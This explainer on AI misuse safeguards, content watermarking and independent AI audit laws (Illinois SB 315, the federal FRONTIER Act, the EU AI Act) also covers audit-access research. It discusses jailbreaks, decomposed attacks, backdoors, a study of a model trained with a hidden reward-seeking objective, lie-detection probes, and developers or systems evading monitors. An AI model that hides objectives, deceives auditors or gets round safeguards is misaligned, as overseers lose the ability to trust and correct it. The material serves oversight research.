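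The NCSC's account fits the idea that safeguards push misuse towards weaker systems, but doesn't prove it. Nobody has shown that these attackers tried a well-protected model first and gave up. They may have chosen open models because those models cost less to run.

The agency also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but "nearly everything" it had seen was preventable with ordinary good security practice. The most useful safeguards against these attacks are therefore steps the victims can take: installing updates, removing forgotten passwords and keys, and closing off exposed systems. An auditor could find every safeguard at a leading AI developer working perfectly while these attacks continued.

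### Do the leading developers' safeguards buy time?

Defenders of safeguards can reply that the leading developers' safeguards still provide what the UK AI Security Institute calls an "adaptation buffer", which lasts until an open model catches up with their models. Attackers who won't wait that long have to spend time and money on jailbreaks.

Open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking ability by about half a year. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Open-weight models*, put the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. For general ability, it found an average lag of four months since January.

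Those numbers depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the public tests may understate the lag.

Some evidence suggests that defenders are using the time. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the agency's later warning, because the attacks it described used old weaknesses rather than newly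 discovered ones.

But a published fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't received them yet. A six-month lead in finding flaws is worth much less if attackers can exploit that delay.

Safeguards on hosted models help most against the hardest attacks. Kimi K3, an open model, was far behind the leading US models at developing exploits, so an attacker who needs the strongest capabilities still has to get past a hosted model's safeguards or wait for open models to catch up. But open models are already good enough for everyday crime against badly maintained systems, and a stronger classifier at Anthropic doesn't make those attacks any harder. An organisation that has ignored a known flaw for years is also unlikely to fix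 it if safeguards give it another six months.

The value of a delay presumably also varies by field. Programmers can write a software fix in days, but a new vaccine usually takes far longer than half a year to develop.

### Marks on AI-made content

Developers can also try to make their models' output recognisable, so that people can identify a fake photograph or a machine-written article. They have two main ways of doing this.

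A provenance mark is a signed record attached to a file. It lists which tool made an image and what edits followed, and its cryptographic signature lets software detect tampering with the record. The record is precise but easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites discard such data when someone uploads a picture.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. For text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method in 2023. Before the model writes each token, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the software nudges the model towards green. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones, and the detector calculates how far the actual count *g* is above that:

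z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

In a text of 200 tokens, 150 green ones give a score of about 7, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts. If someone paraphrases the text and the count drops to 115, the score falls to about 2. Roughly one in fifty ordinary texts would score that high, so a teacher who relied on it would accuse innocent students. Short messages have the same problem even when nobody has altered them. About one in fifty ordinary 20-token messages would have at least 15 green tokens by chance.

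Watermarks in images can be more durable than attached records, but cropping, compression or redrawing the picture with another model can weaken them. Users of open models may also be able to prevent the watermark from being added. The original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step, which users could disable by deleting a line of code.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the cost and the type of content. This rule exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Under the same article, anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose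 that the content is artificial.

The duty to mark AI-generated content also covers providers of open-source systems, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who downloads one of these systems from removing the mark. Marking will therefore mostly identify content from people who have no reason to hide its origin. That still helps a newsroom check a picture's history, as long as nobody treats a missing mark as proof that the picture is real.

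### Harms with no forbidden request

All the safeguards described so far depend on someone being able to identify a bad request or answer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even dangerous knowledge has grey areas, because harm depends on context. For some harms, the individual request may be proper.

A developer's safeguards can miss disparities that appear only across many decisions. Suppose an employer uses a hosted model to rank 100 job applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and the model shortlists 30 from one group and 18 from the other. A classifier has nothing to block, because every prompt is a reasonable request to assess a CV and every answer is polite and relevant. The disparity is visible only to someone who has the totals and knows each applicant's group, which the developer probably doesn't. The developer can and should test the model beforehand on pairs of CVs that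 differ only in the name, but the employer chooses the criteria and the cut-off. An investigator would have to examine the employer's records to learn whether the result was unfair.

Filters are even less able to prevent job losses. If a publisher replaces its translators with a model, each request is for an accurate translation, and the better the model translates, the greater the effect on the translators. People disagree about whether this is a harm to prevent or a change to manage through retraining, taxes or labour law, and a developer can't settle that disagreement by changing what its model refuses.

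A developer's safeguards can contribute to the concentration of power. A company that vets users and releases its best model in stages also decides which businesses, governments and researchers get it first. Fable 5's restrictions on building frontier AI may stop a reckless developer, but they also hold back competitors. Open weights spread that power more widely, which O'Brien and colleagues count among their benefits, but most of the safeguards against misuse are lost. Even if an auditor could confirm that all the restrictions work as described, the public would still have to decide whether one company should impose them.

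## Which laws require independent audits, and what must the auditor check?

American laws on frontier AI cover only *catastrophic risk*, not those wider harms. Illinois defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. An auditor working under such a law has no reason to check whether an employer's model favours one ethnic group. New York City has a separate audit law for hiring software.

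The definition also leaves out part of the cyberattack example. A criminal who uses a model to write ransomware is supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. Developers' frameworks typically cover such misuse, though, and Illinois will require the largest developers to follow theirs.

### Illinois: did the company keep its promises?

The Illinois Senate passed Senate Bill 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, which made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

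The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26, and revenue unrelated to AI counts towards the $500 million. A start-up with a model above the threshold but $400 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but wouldn't need an auditor.

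Summaries of the law differ on what the auditor has to check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower, because it requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Under that section, a large developer must:

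- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its framework.

The auditor therefore checks compliance with both the statute and the company's own framework, because the statute requires the company to follow its framework. But the audit doesn't cover the rest of the Act, such as whistleblower protections or the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An auditor can check whether staff followed the framework's incident-handling procedure, but has no clear mandate to check whether the company told the state on time.

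This may be an oversight. Elsewhere in the Act, Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules only if the federal law requires audits that cover incident reporting, a standard that the state's own audit doesn't clearly meet.

The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. A company whose screen hits the target in its framework would pass on that point, even if the screen missed attacks split into harmless-looking questions. Cooley expects AI audits to verify that safeguards work, but the Illinois Act requires this only where a company has promised a measurable result.

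The auditor must make a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. This is the closest the auditor comes to judging quality. It could expose a safety team that the company ignores, but it wouldn't reveal that a diligent team was working to a weak standard.

A company also takes on more legal risk by promising more. If its framework sets a precise target and the company misses it, the auditor has a deviation to report and the state may have a case. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break. The company can also change its commitments. The Act gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently weaken a promise and release a model before explaining the change.

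Illinois requires the framework to describe the company's approach to using third parties to test for catastrophic risks and check its safeguards. The statute requires only this description, although Cooley lists it as a requirement to use outside evaluators. The yearly compliance audit is the only outside review that Illinois clearly requires.

### Who audits, and who reads the result?

In Illinois, the company chooses its own auditor, which doesn't need a state license. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

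The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established body of professional rules. Frontier AI auditing has no rules as settled, so the first auditors will have to decide how many records to sample and how much evidence is enough.

Under Illinois law, auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require them to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't expressly give auditors access to staff or models, although an auditor could argue that some checks are impossible without it.

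The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it generally has to describe and justify each redaction.

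If the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency requests the report, the company may give them the redacted version too. The Act gives these officials no routine way to read the redacted passages. But the Illinois General Assembly must have expected officials to hold an unredacted report sometimes, perhaps after a lawsuit, because it exempted such reports from public-records requests.

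A company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each repeat. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the audit requirement covers, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the leading developers.

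An unfavourable audit isn't itself a violation, but Cooley warns clients that regulators may use audit reports as roadmaps, because the reports can expose gaps between what a company has written and what it does. This may matter more than the fines, since the attorney general would otherwise have to find those gaps from outside the company.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start registering with the state, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A company that first qualifies after that date gets 90 days before its audit duty begins. The Act requires a company to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the first report. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reports that technology lobbyists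 plan to seek amendments, so the rules could change before the audit duties begin.

### California, New York and Virginia

Apart from its audit requirement, Illinois's law mostly follows those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both of these laws require large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, and each state's attorney general enforces them, but neither law requires an independent audit of compliance.

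California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required them yearly, but the governor vetoed the bill. An early draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. This fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state proposals had stalled, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Illinois went a little further by requiring audits, but its auditors will check whether companies keep promises that the companies wrote themselves.

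Other state bills would regulate the assessors or create new ones. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law. Under the original version of SB 813, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain some legal protection if someone later sued (a safe harbour). Virginia's HB 797, from 2026, also proposes independent verification organizations (IVOs).

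### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states but sorts developers by AI spending as well as revenue.

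A large developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A laboratory with $2 billion in costs and almost no customers might therefore need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois. The reverse might be true of the supermarket chain if it trained its model for $300 million.

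A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the official to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold for operations. If developers could build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

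The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly compliance audit, starting no later than a year after it became law. Its wording closely follows that of Illinois, including the ban on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result. But the audit would check compliance only with the company's framework, not with the bill's other duties, such as the report that accompanies each new model.

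The federal audit would be stronger in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't satisfy the law with vague commitments. Auditors would also have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. They could interview the engineers who run a screen, and presumably watch it work, instead of relying on a written record of its tests.

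The federal government might also see more than Illinois officials do. A company that redacts a published report would have to give the Under Secretary a complete copy. But another clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general access to the audit report in redacted form, which is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. Congress should clarify which clause applies to audits.

### An adequacy assessment every six months

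Very large developers would need the compliance audit and would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

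That is much harder to judge than whether a company kept its promises. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and carries a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. On the simplest reading, the expected loss is $5 billion a year (0.01 × $500 billion), so the model passes. If the chance is really 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion a year and the model fails. The result depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure well.

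The standard is also more permissive than it sounds. In the 1% case, the model passes without a cheap safeguard that might halve the danger. A more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass. The definition also doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit and the people at risk, even though a developer's customers may get most of the benefits while strangers face the danger.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit its proposed tests, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. These plans would therefore largely determine what "acceptable" means in practice. The IVO would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In the second case, it could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem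 and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out.

The IVO would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate over the wording before officials saw it. Then a series of deadlines would begin:

- Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations.
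- Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of the original report, the company sends the government a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The bill also addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern that sound findings quickly go out of date. If new information or a change in the model undermines an earlier conclusion, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

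IVOs would have access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. The company could impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to report any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary could review a redaction that officials thought too broad, and the Under Secretary and the attorney general could each get the complete report on request.

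The ban on fees that depend on the result covers the compliance auditor but not the IVO. For IVOs, the bill leaves rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure to later regulations. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

### What happens after a bad report?

The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. Thirty days without a required audit could bring penalties of $30 million, ten times Illinois's maximum for a single repeat violation. The US attorney general and any state attorneys general who choose to take part could sue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the same daily maximum for breaches of the compliance and IVO provisions.

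The IVO provisions mostly punish procedural failures. A company would face a penalty for not hiring an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the findings. The bill sets no penalty for failing the assessment and doesn't directly require the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A company could meet the deadline by replying that it planned to do very little, and the IVO could respond that this was inadequate. The Under Secretary could make some corrective action compulsory through regulations, so those regulations would matter a great deal.

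An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full written finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, so an order like the June restrictions on Fable 5 would have to follow it if the government gave that reason.

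So a strongly worded report may not lead to a shutdown. A model could fail the IVO's test by a large margin without posing an *imminent* risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". One example, probably a common one, is safeguards that are too weak for next year's model.

The assessments would also be slow to start, because very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence followed in October, companies would have until October 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until spring 2029.

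The bill, H.R. 9925, is still far from becoming law. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it passed in its present form, it would pre-empt state rules on frontier audits, including those of Illinois.

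### Europe: mostly self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act covers some harms that American frontier laws leave out, because it regulates particular uses of AI as well as powerful models. The uses it classes as "high-risk" include ranking job applicants, marking exams and helping decide who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

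For most of these systems, the provider does the check itself, and no outside review is required first. The company that sells the CV-ranking model, for example, reviews its own paperwork, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the label found on European toys and appliances.

An outside assessment is compulsory only in some cases, usually when the AI is part of a product, such as a medical device, for which existing safety law already requires an independent check. A *notified body*, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved, then examines the AI requirements along with the rest of the product. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, also need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official European technical standards and chooses to assess the system itself.

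A notified body that examines a biometric system reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents, and can see the data used for training and testing. It can run its own tests if the provider's evidence is unconvincing. It gets access to the trained model only when other reasonable methods have failed. Unlike an Illinois audit report, the resulting certificate is legally required before the provider can sell the system. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

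Cooley finds a similar approach in Vietnam, where high-risk systems must undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Act requires the provider to evaluate such a model and reduce its risks, but not to get an outside audit. A voluntary code of practice contains the more specific commitment, and companies can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act.

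Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff. The code lets a company skip the outside tests if it shows that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. A company can also skip them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. These evaluators test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed its rules.

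The table compares the main outside checks.

| Check | Trigger | Question | Access | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Did the company follow Section 10, including its own framework? | Necessary materials | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, per violation |
| Federal bill: compliance audit | Over 10^26 operations; over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Did the company follow its framework? | Materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
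| Federal bill: IVO assessment | Over 10^26 operations; over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk? | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report; government gets the full one | Up to $1 million per violation per day, mostly for procedural failures |
| EU notified body | Some biometric systems and regulated products | Does the system meet the Act's requirements? | For biometrics: documents and data, with the model as a last resort | No full report | No lawful sale; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
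| EU code: external evaluation | Model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | The model and information needed to test it | Summary where needed | Code is voluntary; breaking the AI Act can cost €15 million or 3% of turnover |

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that providers need for self-assessment were running late. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Models on the market before those duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

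## How much access does an auditor need?

Illinois will let auditors see whatever materials are reasonably necessary for an audit, and the FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems. How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework. To find out whether its engineers follow it, an auditor needs internal records and probably has to talk to the engineers.

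### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor examines the company with the cyberattack screen. Brundage and colleagues recommend how to audit a frontier developer, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for any kind of AI system.

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. If the auditor looks only at the main chatbot, it may miss an internal model that runs without the screen, or a version with looser settings for one large customer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: a finding that is true of the part examined but misleading about the company. They want auditors to consider the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, and to be free to widen the scope in response to what they find.

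The standard here includes the company's promise to block at least 95% of 500 known malicious requests. Nobody has agreed on detailed enough criteria for frontier AI in general. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass marks later.

A contract settles what the auditor may see, where they may see it, and what happens to the information afterwards. If the company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against the company, as financial auditors do. Kim and colleagues have a separate grade for systems that an auditor had too little access to assess.

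The auditor gathers evidence such as test logs, source code, incident reports and records of release decisions. The auditor should choose which log entries to examine, because the company could select only those from days when the system performed well.

In the testing stage, the auditor reruns the 500 requests and then tries its own, including attacks split into harmless-looking questions. It also has to confirm that it is testing the model customers use. The company shouldn't see the new requests or train on them. Auditors can hide distinctive text in their requests to help them detect later whether a model has trained on them.

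Interviews can reveal what the documents leave out. Kim and colleagues interview people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders and developers to the system's users and the people it affects. An engineer might mention that the team switches the screen off whenever it slows the service down, which no policy document would record.

Kim and colleagues reach findings by grading both the process and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The two grades can differ, for example when a screen works well today but nobody has planned how to maintain it. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and Brundage and colleagues want a record of its objections and the auditor's replies.

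The final report gives the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The board receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

On the next visit, the auditor checks whether the company has carried out the recommendations and, if not, why. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a major release or serious incident. They propose that software monitor the settings that can change from day to day.

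Kim and colleagues tried their procedure on a large private firm's document-tagging tool, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. They found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging, but neither organisation was a frontier developer, and the firm had already retired its tool. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the procedure would work at a company that keeps changing its models and has valuable secrets to protect.

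### Four levels of assurance

An auditor could spend three weeks or several years on those steps. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence the findings deserve. The costs in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026. An API is an interface that lets software send requests to a model.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
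|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything deliberately hidden | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
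| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internal workings of all models; training data; any process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

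At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. The auditor would typically conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't count this as an audit. They still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, because auditors can do it now and it provides more evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

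At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It might repeat a sample of the company's tests and ask staff in different teams how a release decision was really made. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked test results. The auditor would have a fair chance of learning that engineers switch the screen off, unless this happened only in a product or period it didn't sample.

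Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading developers aim for AAL-2 soon, and they argue for more assurance where a mistaken audit would do more harm. In January they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit costs a company with $500 million in yearly revenue 0.2% of that revenue. Qualified auditors are probably harder to find.

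The two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than deception. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 assumes the company may be trying to cheat. AAL-4 auditors would account for the company's computing power to detect hidden training runs, and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this approach from arms control, and think a US-Chinese agreement on AI safety might need it. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

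The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Its auditors may read internal documents as sensitive as those in an AAL-2 audit, but the law doesn't expressly give them even the API access of AAL-1.

### Why black-box access may be too little

Much of the current debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of leading models had only black-box access, sometimes with limited background documents. Some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that some other method, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code.

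Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Their basic objection is that nobody can try every possible input, so black-box tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. These tests are especially unreliable for finding rare failures, such as those caused by a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Black-box auditors also can't test a system's parts separately. If the company's product turns down a request for ransomware, the auditor doesn't know whether a filter blocked it or the model refused, so it can't tell what would happen if an attacker got past one of them. And a company that knows the test questions can correct its system's answers to them while leaving the underlying flaw in place.

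With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, which makes searching for attacks much more efficient. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, where they could do this calculation. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether dangerous abilities return, or study its internal activity. For example, if no classifier can tell from a chatbot's internal activity whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations that the chatbot doesn't pander to users' politics.

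Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. The developer's own test results show which risks it has already examined, and its training data may reveal the source of a problem.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect, and that people working without white-box access have written some of the best attacks on language models. Their paper reviews techniques but doesn't measure how much more an auditor finds with each kind of access.

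In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs. They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would rate highly. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

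This result supports Casper and colleagues, but there was only one API team, and a more skilled one might have succeeded. The winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show that white-box access alone would have been enough.

### What do access, data and computing each add?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho varied access, data and compute together to see how far one can make up for another. They replaced the human auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained on cases with known answers and then tested on new ones.

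At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's answer. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. Where more of one resource can make up for less of another, the curve shows how much more is needed.

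They simulated three audits:

- *Fairness*: how far apart are a model's average decisions for two groups?
- *Manipulation*: when the auditor asks about one input, does the developer secretly return the model's response to a different one?
- *Lies*: is a language model's reply a lie?

For fairness, they measured the average error in the estimated gap. For the other two, they used AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

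| Audit | Models audited | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 1 to 3 percentage points | Cuts the error by 4 to 10 points, given a reasonably large probe | Cuts the error by 2 to 10 points |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
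| Lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | First visible hidden layer adds 0.13; each later one adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

Access mattered little for fairness because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see. It is harder to collect enough outputs to estimate the gap accurately. In the earlier hiring example, the model shortlisted 30% of one group and 18% of the other. An auditor who estimated that 12-point gap from 50 decisions per group would typically be off by about 8 points. With 5,000 decisions per group, the typical error would be less than 1 point.

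Manipulation is different because the false answer is plausible. Suppose the auditor asks about an applicant the model rejects, and the company instead reports the model's answer for a similar applicant it accepts. The answer "accept" doesn't reveal the switch, so the probe did no better than chance when given only the answers, however many it had. Hidden layers can reveal the switch because they carry information about the input the model actually processed. Adding the first layer, which is closest to the input, raised the probe's AUROC by 0.05 even when it already had all the others.

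The size of this benefit depends on how carefully the company cheats. Goyal and colleagues made each false response match the true one closely in confidence. In an earlier version, they used the response to the nearest input with the opposite answer, and an auditor could detect the switch almost perfectly from the score behind the answer alone. Their simulated developer also handed over genuine hidden layers from the wrong input. A real company might try to forge those too, although faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

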